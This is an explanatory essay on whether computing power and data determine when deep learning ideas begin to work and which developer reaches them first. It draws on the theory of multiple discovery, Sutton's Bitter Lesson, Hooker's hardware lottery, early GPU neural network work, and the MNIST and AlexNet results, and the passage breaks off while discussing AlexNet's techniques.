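# Do compute and data decide when deep learning ideas start to work, and who gets there first?

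## What exactly is being claimed about compute, data and the timing of ideas?

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network, a program that searches for the same small patterns all over an image, to read handwritten digits. They used backpropagation, which is still the standard way to train a neural network. Convolutional networks became the dominant method in computer vision only after 2012, when one won an image recognition contest by a wide margin.

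Several of the main ideas in deep learning, the branch of AI that trains neural networks with many layers, did not work well when they were first proposed. A common explanation is that the ideas were sound but the computers and datasets were too small. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, an attack on a well-known review of the field, cites one piece of evidence for this. In 2010, a network trained with plain backpropagation on distorted copies of the training images set a new record on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. This suggests that better use of modern hardware mattered more than better algorithms.

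From there it is a short walk to a view about competition. If hardware decides when an idea starts to work, then companies with the same hardware should get there together, and a company with more of it should get there first whether or not it keeps secrets. That chain of thought contains three separate claims:

- The waiting claim: many ideas that researchers proposed early gave useful results only once compute (computing power), data and model size had grown enough.
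- The convergence claim: developers with similar resources therefore reach the same idea at about the same time.
- The lead claim: a developer's access to compute predicts its lead time better than its secrecy does. Lead time here means the time between one developer reaching a capability and a given rival reaching it.

None of these follows from the one before it. Showing why takes a little vocabulary.

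### Training, FLOP and scaling laws

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, into an output, such as a probability for each of the ten digits. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. Small networks have thousands of parameters and large ones have hundreds of billions.

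Training is the search for good parameter values. The computer runs the network on an example, measures how wrong the output was, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* stresses that these changes are small and must be repeated over thousands, millions or even trillions of examples. The hard part is knowing which way to shift each parameter. Backpropagation finds all the directions at once. It works backwards from the error at the output through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each parameter contributed. Testing the parameters one at a time would take a million trial runs for a single step in a network with a million parameters.

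Researchers measure the cost of all this in floating point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of such operations that go into training a model, so it is an amount and not a speed. For language models there is a handy estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 comes from counting. Running the network forward costs about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass costs about twice as much again. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need ten years for that. A thousand such chips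 would need under four days if they ran at full speed, which in practice they never do. (The estimate leaves out some smaller costs, and for models that use only part of their parameters on each token, only the active part counts.)

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its compute, size or training data. A simple version is

error = E + A × C^(−b)

where C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and b are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. Suppose b is 0.05. Ten times more compute then cuts the part of the error above the floor by about 11 percent, and halving that part takes about a million times more compute. Progress along such a curve is expensive, but one can predict it.

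The curves also make the waiting claim more precise. The curve for a new idea may cross the curve for an established method. The new idea then looks like a failure at compute levels below the crossing and outperforms the established method above it. The threshold compute of an idea is the amount below which it gives no useful gain over the method it would replace. In its strict form, the waiting claim is that many early ideas had a threshold far above the compute anyone could obtain when the ideas first appeared.

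In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) trace the start of the deep learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to the first use of graphics chips for training. This matches the claim that ideas wait for compute. But they also note that the inventors of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used about as much data and compute as had been available before. A shortage of chips probably did not delay the transformer, so the claim does not fit every idea.

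"Compute" can mean at least three things: the amount used for one training run, the amount used for experiments, or the total a company owns. Arguments about timing go wrong when people confuse them. For example, a company with 20,000 chips might use 10% of their running time over a year for the training run that produces its new model, 40% for experiments, most of them small and many of them failures, and 50% for serving customers. The waiting claim is mainly about the compute for one run, since that determines whether an idea can reach its threshold. Compute for experiments matters more to the convergence claim, because developers find out that an idea works by running experiments. Total compute is a stock of hardware, measured in chips or operations per second, and two companies with equal stocks can have very different amounts left for research if one has twice as many customers.

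### Why one claim does not lead to the next

Suppose the waiting claim is true and an idea needs 10²¹ FLOP to work. Two developers, North and South, both have that much compute from January 2020. Someone at North remembers an old paper, tries the method in March, and it works. Nobody at South has read the paper and the team is busy with something else, so they don't test the idea until 2024. Compute determined when the idea could first work, but it didn't cause the four-year gap between North and South.

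The convergence claim also needs an assumption about how quickly developers find the idea once the threshold has passed. Suppose that from then on, two developers each have the same constant chance per unit of time of finding it, independently of each other. If each takes five years on average, the average gap between their arrivals is also five years. If each takes three months on average, the average gap is three months. The date at which the threshold passed doesn't affect the gap. The convergence claim therefore depends on how hard people are searching in the right place, and a developer can have plenty of chips but very few people looking.

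The convergence claim can be true without settling the lead claim. For example, suppose two large developers have 100 units of compute each, two small ones have 10 each, and developers of equal size always arrive within weeks of each other, as the convergence claim requires. If the large pair publish their method, the small pair copy it and catch up in two months. If the large pair keep it secret, the small pair need two years to work it out. The difference in compute is tenfold in both cases, but the lead is twelve times longer under secrecy, so someone predicting the lead in this example would need to know about secrecy and could ignore compute.

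If rivals all have the same compute, compute cannot predict who is ahead. The lead claim can therefore only be about developers with unequal resources, a case the convergence claim does not cover. The lead claim could hold even if the convergence claim were false. For example, each idea might have a single inventor whom everyone else copies at once, so that developers differ only in who has enough compute to run the recipe at full size.

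That last possibility resembles an argument that Sastry and colleagues make about what governments could control. They point out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, while chips are physical objects that can be withheld. If they are right, knowledge should even out between rivals sooner than hardware does. This is a reason to take the lead claim seriously, but a weak one, because a secret that is hard to contain may still take eighteen months to leak, and its holder keeps the advantage until then.

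### The older theory of multiple discovery

The convergence claim is much older than deep learning. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, in an article called *Are Inventions Inevitable?* For example, four men observed sunspots in 1611, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both came up with the telephone in 1876. Godin (2010) describes the theory that went with the list in *Innovation Without the Word*. Ogburn thought that invention depended on mental ability, the "culture base" (the existing stock of knowledge, tools and devices) and a society's attitude towards the new. Ogburn and Thomas argued by elimination that culture must explain when inventions come, because inherited ability hardly changes over a few generations while culture changes fast.

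Some of this reads like an early version of the waiting claim. Ogburn's example was the aeroplane, which needed an engine both light and powerful, so steam engines were unsuitable. But he acknowledged that he could not explain why nobody had built an aeroplane ten years earlier, because no one knew how to describe the necessary conditions fully enough.

Robert Merton, the sociologist who did most to develop the idea, went further in a 1961 paper, *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on Merton's work, quotes his hypothesis that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that seem to have only one author, so the single discoveries are the ones that need explaining. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, quotes Merton crediting Francis Bacon with identifying the main causes: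 knowledge accumulates, scientists interact, and they follow methodical procedures. Merton (1963) gave a fuller account in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, arguing that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Compute and data would count as tools, whereas the condition South lacked was attention from other investigators.

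Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of this kind prove only that multiple discovery is possible. They leave out discoveries made only once, so they can't show how common multiple discovery is. The 1922 list also allows long gaps, counting Gregor Mendel's 1865 work on heredity together with its rediscovery by three botanists in 1900. An example with a 35-year gap doesn't help predict whether two AI companies will finish within the same quarter.

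*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) classes 64 of 80 annotated Nobel Prize-winning papers as simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of those 64 cases, the same authors spread a finding over several publications, which leaves 34 independent ones, or about 43% of the 80. That supports Merton less strongly than 64 would, and the sample is small and very unusual.

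Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, worked on a far larger scale. They used a citation measure that is high when later papers cite a work without also citing the sources it built on, a sign that it has displaced them. From articles published between 1900 and 2020, they took 12,564 highly cited papers that scored well on this measure, and counted two papers as versions of the same breakthrough if both had displaced the same earlier work. Breakthroughs did come in groups, but a few groups were far too big to fit the Poisson distribution expected if many scientists each had a small, independent chance of success. Li and colleagues conclude that Merton was right about inevitability, although his mathematics was wrong.

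The test is loose, since two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery. The discoveries' independence is also doubtful. One of their examples is the double helix of DNA, which they credit separately to Watson and Crick and to Franklin and Gosling in 1953, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results before they published.

Convolutional networks do not fit the theory neatly either, because nobody had to rediscover them. They were already in print but had little effect until conditions changed. Whitty gives a close parallel from mathematics, a theorem about groups of permutations that Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott proved independently in 1979. It later turned out that Camille Jordan had most of it in a book of 1870. According to the mathematician Peter Cameron, the most likely reason for the neglect is that the theorem had little use until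 the classification of finite simple groups, a vast collective proof, gave it one. So the waiting claim and the convergence claim can both hold for a single idea.

Merton qualified his claim that discoveries are inevitable. If too few competent people work on a problem, he warned, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while. Nobody can say how many people are enough, because historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed. This matters when few people can use the necessary tools. Whitty suspects that technically demanding methods in mathematics make simultaneous proofs rarer, because the few people who can use them know one another and coordinate. In 1998 a doctoral student in such a group proved a conjecture from 1977, and Whitty thinks the chance of anyone else proving it that year was remote. Anyone with a telescope could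 find sunspots in 1611, but if only three or four companies can afford to test an idea at the size where it works, there may be too few searchers for Merton's argument to apply.

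## Why do general methods tend to win once more computing power arrives?

While neural networks waited for better hardware, many AI researchers worked on something else. They wrote their own knowledge into programs: principles of chess, facts about speech sounds, descriptions of what an edge looks like in a picture. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with a numerical reward for success), thinks this was mostly a mistake. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. The argument has four steps:

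1. The cost of a unit of computation falls exponentially.
2. Researchers plan as if the computation available to them were constant, because a typical project ends before the change becomes large.
3. Building in human knowledge helps at first, but the gains level off and the knowledge can even get in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from search or learning on a much larger scale. (Search means having the computer try out many possibilities, such as sequences of chess moves.)

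Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a program full of expert rules gets 10% of cases wrong and never improves. A learning method gets 40% wrong today, and its error rate follows 40% × C^(−0.2), where C is compute relative to today. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, then after three years compute has grown 2.8-fold and the learning method's error rate has fallen only to about 32%, so a researcher with three years of funding is still right to write rules. After 20 years, compute has grown 1,024-fold and the two methods have the same error rate. After 30 years, the learning method makes half as many errors as the rules.

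Sutton gives three reasons why researchers tend not to combine general methods with built-in human knowledge. Time spent on one approach is time not spent on the other, people become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about AI, objects in his notes on the essay that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. In the example above, the wait is 20 years because the exponent is 0.2, and it would be 40 years if the exponent were 0.1. Sutton's argument gives no way to work out the exponent in advance, so nobody can use it to decide when to switch.

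### The four cases

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, with a massive search on special hardware. Sutton recalls that the win dismayed most computer chess researchers, who had tried to use human understanding of the game and dismissed Deep Blue's method as brute force. But Deep Blue also relied on human knowledge. Nielsen points out that it examined about 200 million positions per second at its peak and judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from chess expertise. One feature, which was critical in the second game of the match, gave a rook about half credit for a file blocked by a pawn if that pawn might capture an enemy pawn. Two decades later, DeepMind's AlphaZero fit Sutton's account much better, since it started with only the rules and learned by playing itself. Nielsen guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue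 in 1997.

Computer Go followed the same pattern as chess about 20 years later. Programs that relied on special features of the game gave way to search combined with a value function, a learned estimate of how likely a position is to lead to a win. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), Sutton described DeepMind's AlphaGo as in some sense a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program from the early 1990s, with an innovation in how the search worked. Of the four cases, this one best supports the waiting claim, because much of the method had already worked on a smaller game.

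In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants programmed in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a series of unseen states and estimate from recordings how likely each state is to produce a given sound. The statistical methods won. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, recalls Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of statistical speech recognition, joking that his recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. Deep learning later did better with even less built-in knowledge.

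Sutton's last case is computer vision. Researchers used to design detectors for edges or for SIFT features, which describe distinctive patches of an image so that a program can find them again in another image. Networks that learned their own detectors replaced these. In both vision and speech, training sets grew along with compute, so compute alone doesn't explain why the learned methods won.

The general method won in all four cases, but a list of successes cannot show how common success is. Clancy makes the same complaint about lists of multiple discoveries. Nielsen gives the factoring of large whole numbers as an opposing case, where better algorithms that came from human understanding have contributed far more than faster chips.

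### Moravec on raw computing power

The view is older than Sutton's essay. In 1976, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* that a shortage of computing power was holding AI back and causing researchers to misdirect their effort. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he compared the retina with programs that detect edges and motion, and estimated that matching it would take about a billion instructions per second. Because the brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

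Moravec's account of AI research also weakens Sutton's second step. He wrote that computers became far cheaper between about 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions per second because the savings had gone into giving more researchers their own machines. If that is right, researchers who planned as if their compute were constant were correct during that period.

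### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, agreed that hardware strongly influences which ideas succeed, but did not agree that the best ideas therefore win. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), she uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

An early example is the analytical engine, which Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s to carry out, in theory, any computation. He never built it, partly because he had trouble making parts precise enough. Others rediscovered its main concepts, such as memory and conditional branching, about a century later, when they could use electronics to show that the concepts worked.

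The engine is more an example of an idea that had to wait than of a lottery, because no worse design beat Babbage's by being easier to make. Neural networks are closer to a lottery. To compute one layer of a network, a machine multiplies a table of weights by a list of inputs. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, that takes a million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. The standard processor, the CPU, is good at long sequences of varied instructions but does few things at once. Data also has to travel between the CPU and its memory along a single channel, the "von Neumann bottleneck", so the processor is often idle until the next weights arrive. Graphics processors (GPUs), which companies developed for games and animation, do many simple multiplications at once, and researchers began to use them for neural networks in the 2000s.

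Engineers built parallel computers in the 1980s, but Hooker notes that most of them suited logic programs in languages such as LISP and Prolog. AI students also had to learn those languages. Researchers may have written rules partly because their tools ran rules well, which is a kinder explanation of what Sutton calls a mistake.

Hooker suggests that the capsule network, a 2017 design for image recognition, may be losing out today because it suits current hardware poorly. An ordinary convolutional network can detect an eye, a nose and a mouth without keeping good track of how they are arranged. A capsule is a group of units that together represent whether a part is present, where it is and how it is oriented. The network sends this output to the capsule for whichever larger object best fits the positions of all the parts. These steps are hard to express as large matrix multiplications. Hooker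 cites 2019 work by Paul Barham and Michael Isard, who found that capsule networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips (TPUs).

This shows that capsule networks had a handicap, but not that they would have won without it. In *Import AI 143*, Clark (2019) describes a capsule-based system that set new records on three collections of handwritten characters, but did very badly on pictures of clothing when it had few examples to learn from. Nobody has compared capsule networks with other methods on chips made for capsules, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to say how an idea would have done on different hardware.

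### Where Sutton and Hooker disagree

Sutton treats computation as a single quantity that keeps getting cheaper. In Hooker's account, how fast a chip performs an operation depends on the kind of operation. Suppose method A needs 10²¹ FLOP, nearly all in large matrix multiplications, and runs at 50% of a chip's top speed. Method B needs 10²⁰ FLOP but consists of small steps that suit the chip poorly, so it runs at 1% of top speed. B does a tenth of the arithmetic but takes five times as long. On a chip that ran both at 50%, B would finish in a tenth of A's time.

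Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and the investment pays off only if the use for the chip lasts more than three years. Chip companies therefore build for methods that already have customers, and B has none because it has no chip. This weakens the reply Sutton could make, that someone will eventually build the chip if B is that good.

I think the two are less opposed than they look, since they are mostly talking about different choices.

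Sutton compares learning from data with writing knowledge in by hand. Capsule networks also learn from data, so their failure does not count against his claim. The evidence on this broad choice favours Sutton, because statistical speech recognition and TD-Gammon both succeeded on ordinary CPUs, long before GPUs gave neural networks an advantage. Hooker offers a plausible mechanism for why one learning method wins over another, but it has not been cleanly tested.

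Both essays imply an explanation for simultaneous discovery, though neither discusses it. If Sutton is right, only a few methods keep improving as compute grows, so rivals who keep adding compute end up with those methods, whatever chips they use. If Hooker is right, rivals converge because they use the same chips, which run the same methods efficiently, and a company with unusual chips should end up with different methods. As long as everyone uses GPUs, the two predictions are the same. Google's TPUs don't provide a test either, because Google also designed them around matrix multiplication.

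Both predictions are about which method rivals settle on, not when they do so. Two developers could adopt the same method four years apart, as North and South did. Hooker dates the invention and reinventions of backpropagation to 1963, 1976 and 1988.

### How much human design is left?

About a week after Sutton's essay came out, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that the successes it cites contain a great deal of human knowledge. His main example is convolution. For an image of 200 by 200 pixels, a layer that connects all 40,000 inputs to 40,000 units has 1.6 billion weights, while a convolutional filter that slides one 5-by-5 pattern over the image has 25 weights. Designers could use so few because they knew in advance that a cat is a cat wherever it appears. Brooks thinks that making a network learn this for itself would take many orders of magnitude more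 computation.

Sutton's essay acknowledges that modern vision networks keep convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". But it also lists symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in, and an object staying the same when it moves is a symmetry, so the two passages are hard to reconcile. Attention, the operation in transformers that weighs each word of a text against the others, is also a human design, though it assumes less than convolution does about where the relevant information lies. Perhaps the defensible version of the lesson is that researchers should build in few assumptions, and none that rule out correct answers.

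Strong assumptions work well in some fields. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, which models particle physics on a grid. Cranmer says traditional deep learning is almost hopeless there but works once researchers build in the symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested in reply that the bitter lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express in mathematics.

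Brooks also argues that human effort has only moved into labelling data and designing networks. His objection about Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, has held up less well. He cited reports that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was stretching from one year towards twenty, but developers kept increasing their compute with specialised chips and much larger budgets. This changes Sutton's first step and affects competition, because larger budgets, unlike falling prices, help only the developers who have them.

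Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, thought that Sutton had neglected data. Welling's reply, which Clark quotes, rests on the bias-variance tradeoff. For predictions of a number, the expected squared error splits into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is error from wrong assumptions in the model, and variance is error from chance features of the particular training set. A flexible model has little bias but a lot of variance, which more data reduces. So a model needs human assumptions to fill the gaps only when it has too little data. Welling's example is the self-driving car, which needs built-in knowledge such as physics because compute alone cannot solve most of its problems.

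This also explains why games suit Sutton's argument so well. A program can generate training data by playing Go against itself, so more compute produces more data. A self-driving car can't learn about accidents this way, because it would have to crash too many times on real roads. Outside games and simulations, an idea may therefore need a minimum amount of data as well as compute before it works, and more chips will not supply the missing data.

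### A test on 20 years of vision papers

In *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, Yousefi and Collins (2024) looked for signs of the lesson in about 200 papers a year from 2005 to 2024, sampled from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Three language models scored each title and abstract from 0 to 10 on five questions, including how far the method relied on learning rather than hand engineering and how well it would scale with computation. Yousefi and Collins then tested whether the scores predicted citations among papers from the same year.

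Scores for learning and scalability rose over the period, most sharply from 2015 to 2020, but scores for search did not. The total score explained 5% or less of the variation in citations (on a logarithmic scale) in every year up to 2014, then 17% in 2015 and 13% in both 2016 and 2017. In 2015, each extra point out of 50 was associated with about 15% more citations. The relationship later weakened, with the score explaining 0.2% of the variation in 2021 and 9% in 2024.

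The study documents how quickly opinion in the field changed, but it is a weak test of Sutton's claim. The instructions to the language models listed deep learning as an example of what should score highly and hand-crafted features as an example of what should not, so the scores partly measure whether a paper used deep learning. The models also scored the papers with hindsight about which methods won. Citations measure popularity, not performance. Hooker's theory also predicts the same pattern, since papers whose methods suited GPUs would have become popular too.

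### Language models and the limits of scale

Rogers doubts that large language models are an example of the lesson, though they look like its greatest success, because they learn from text that people wrote. On this view, more scale has meant more human knowledge rather than less. Rogers argues that artificial text does not help much, because it can teach a model the form of a summary but cannot supply new facts to summarise. This argument is convincing for facts about the world but less so for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer that no person has written down.

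Sutton is undecided about whether language models are an instance of the lesson. He told Patel that they clearly use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson. Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and add learning from experience afterwards. Sutton answered that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle but has always turned out badly in practice, because people get locked into it. He admitted that this explanation was speculation. Developers have since made a lot of progress by combining the two approaches, so the lock-in has yet to appear. Sutton also said that the lesson describes 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

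Hooker has since turned from the choice of chips to the value of scale. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asks whether bigger is always better. In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker argues that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. One example in the essay is Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters but outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, reports that Hooker found the same trend over two years of entries on a public leaderboard.

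However, training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Falcon trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion. The estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10²³ for Llama, so the smaller model has 22 times fewer parameters but used only about five times less compute. That is still a large reduction, and Hooker credits such progress to techniques that add little training compute. One is distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, although the stronger model has to be trained first. Hooker also expects gains from using more compute when a model answers a question, which is close to the search that Sutton recommended. If Hooker is right about the training techniques, two developers with equal compute can get very different results because one of them knows better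 techniques.

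## Did neural networks wait for graphics processors and large datasets?

In 2012, a convolutional network from the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a contest in which programs name the objects in photographs. The win made convolutional networks dominant, although the main parts of the network had been published more than 20 years earlier.

Kunihiko Fukushima built the first deep convolutional network, the Neocognitron, in Japan in 1979. Layers that searched for small patterns alternated with layers that shrank the image by summarising neighbouring outputs, and later convolutional networks kept this layout. Fukushima did not train it with backpropagation, although Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, traces that method to a 1970 publication by Seppo Linnainmaa. Paul Werbos proposed using it on neural networks in 1982, Alex Waibel combined it with convolution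 for speech in 1987, and LeCun's team did the same for images in 1989. (Schmidhuber has a stake in this history, which covers the Swiss group he led, but the dates are easy to check. Hooker's earlier date of 1963 for backpropagation seems to count one of its precursors.)

The amount of compute that convolution plus backpropagation needs depends on the task. Bell Labs' computers were enough in 1989 for LeCun's network to read small grey images of the ten digits well, but recognising a thousand kinds of object in colour photographs took much more. The claim that neural networks had to wait therefore applies to harder tasks. Hsu (2025) writes in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that neural networks could not consistently beat other learning methods until the web supplied far more data and graphics chips supplied cheap parallel computation, both from outside AI.

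### Who first put neural networks on graphics chips?

Until 2007, anyone who wanted a GPU to do something other than graphics had to rewrite the calculation as a series of graphics operations. This was hard to program and debug, but several groups did it once GPUs became faster than CPUs. Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung ran a shallow network on a GPU in 2004. Dave Steinkraus and colleagues followed with a two-layer network in 2005, and Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues with a convolutional network in 2006. In 2007 the chip company NVIDIA released CUDA, which let people program its GPUs in a language similar to C. In 2009 Rajat Raina and colleagues at Stanford trained networks with up to 100 million parameters on GPUs, and Dominik Scherer and Sven Behnke ran convolutional networks about a hundred times faster than on a CPU.

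The five results, which appeared in about five years, include perhaps two independent starts, Oh and Jung's and Patrice Simard's, about a year apart. Steinkraus and Chellapilla both worked with Simard at Microsoft, so their papers belong to one line of work. The groups of 2009 had CUDA and could read what the others had published. This makes the five results look less like a multiple discovery set off by a new chip.

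This is still a good example of convergence, which probably happened because the step was small. GPUs suit the arithmetic of neural networks, and thousands of researchers owned one, so Merton's condition that enough people be looking was easy to meet. But these results did not start the deep learning boom. The early speedups were modest, and eight years passed between Oh and Jung's paper and the Toronto group's win.

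### A very plain network on a fast chip

The best evidence that a lack of compute had held neural networks back is the 2010 MNIST record from IDSIA, Schmidhuber's laboratory in Lugano. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained ordinary networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, on MNIST's 60,000 training images.

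At the time, many researchers believed that plain backpropagation failed in networks with many layers. The error signal is multiplied by some factor at each layer on its way back. If the factor is 0.3, the signal shrinks to about 0.2% of its original size after five layers, and the layers nearest the input hardly learn. The usual remedy was pretraining, which meant first training each layer by itself on unlabelled data. Cireşan and colleagues asked whether deep networks really failed or only needed more training time.

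They used no pretraining and no convolution. They updated the weights after every image and slowly reduced the size of the updates. On a GTX 280, a graphics card made for gamers, the main calculations ran 40 times faster than on an ordinary processor. The five networks did as follows on the 10,000 test images:

| Units in each hidden layer | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
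| 1000, 500 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 1500, 1000, 500 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 2000, 1500, 1000, 500 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 2500, 2000, 1500, 1000, 500 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| nine layers of 1000 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

The best earlier error rates were 0.39% and 0.40%, both from convolutional networks. The difference between 0.35% and 0.39% is four images out of 10,000, which could easily be chance, but the plainest method available still matched much more complicated ones.

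Without the graphics card, the best network would have taken about 190 days to train instead of five. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that processor cores were at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried such networks on MNIST, more than a decade earlier. At that speed, training would have taken over ten years, which is consistent with the claim that neural networks had to wait for faster hardware.

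Another figure from Cireşan and colleagues makes hardware look less decisive. Networks with up to 12 million weights got below 1% error in less than two hours on a GPU. The same training would have taken about 80 hours on an ordinary 2010 processor, and a little over two months on one from the late 1990s. So a patient researcher without a GPU could have found out that large plain networks work, though not how well. Cireşan and colleagues knew of no published attempt. One reason they give is that deep networks did not at first seem better than shallow ones, so part of the delay came from a mistaken belief.

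The experiment also relied on deforming the training images. Before each pass through the training set, the program rotated, stretched or slanted every digit and added elastic distortions that imitate the uncontrolled movements of hand muscles, so the network almost never trained on the same image twice. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, tested how much this helped small networks with one hidden layer of 800 units. Seven of these had error rates between 1.72% and 1.91% when they trained on the original images, and between 0.62% and 0.72% when they trained on deformed ones.

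Deformed training images cut a small network's error from about 1.8% to 0.7%, and a larger network trained for longer cut it to 0.35%. The two also depend on each other, because a large network without enough varied examples memorises its training set. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (Schmidhuber, 2013) reports an error of 0.95% for plain backpropagation when the only change to the images was a small shift.

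The case for compute still holds, because the elastic distortions were not new. Simard and colleagues had published them in 2003, and had already reached an error rate of 0.70% with a network of 800 hidden units. Between 2003 and 2010 the algorithm and the distortions stayed nearly the same, the networks got bigger and deeper, and the error rate halved. Deforming images also turns compute into data, much as a Go program does by playing itself, but doing it right takes human knowledge. The 2010 group rotated the digits 1 and 7 less than the others, because a tilted 1 looks like a 7.

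### From Lugano to Toronto

The same group then moved to convolutional networks on GPUs. Their system, later called DanNet after Dan Cireşan, won a contest on Chinese handwriting in May 2011 and one on traffic signs that August. On the traffic signs, it made half as many errors as people and a third as many as the closest rival neural network. It won two more contests in 2012, on images of brain tissue and of breast cancer cells. These wins did not change computer vision, which Hsu attributes to the small size of the datasets.

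ImageNet was much bigger. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. It had five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million parameters. It learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from 1.2 million labelled examples. A GTX 580 graphics card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so they put half of the units on each of two cards, which exchanged data only at certain layers. Training took five to six days, with about 90 passes through the data.

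The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It reached 15.3% by averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on all 15 million images in the full ImageNet collection. A single network that used only the contest's data scored 18.2%, which is a fairer measure of the design and still eight points better than the runner-up. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that all their experiments suggested the results could be improved "simply by waiting" for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

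The choice of problem, rather than compute, explains why this happened in Toronto and not in Lugano. Both groups used graphics cards that a student could afford, and Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. The Swiss group had been winning contests with a similar kind of network for 16 months. In Toronto, Ilya Sutskever, a fellow student, believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, and talked Krizhevsky into trying ImageNet. Krizhevsky had already written a fast GPU program for convolutional networks to use on a much smaller set of images. Hsu reports that he then spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network. At five or six days per run, one machine can complete about 65 full runs in a year.

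The two groups were also not independent in Merton's sense. The AlexNet paper cites the Swiss work and compares its own two-card layout with it. Schmidhuber says that the Toronto group adopted his group's design, but Krizhevsky's earlier program suggests that the two groups did much of their work in parallel.

It was possible to get enough compute without GPUs. In 2012 Google trained a network to recognise cats on 16,000 processor cores. Hooker notes that another group did the same task a year later with two processor cores and four GPUs, and calls the GPU's suitability for neural networks a fluke. A very rich developer could have skipped some of the wait for GPUs, but it was the graphics card that made it possible for two students to take part.

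### Was it the new techniques instead?

AlexNet also used techniques that LeCun's 1989 network lacked, and one could argue that these explain its success. Krizhevsky and colleagues rank the unusual features of their design by importance, with the rectified linear unit (ReLU) first.

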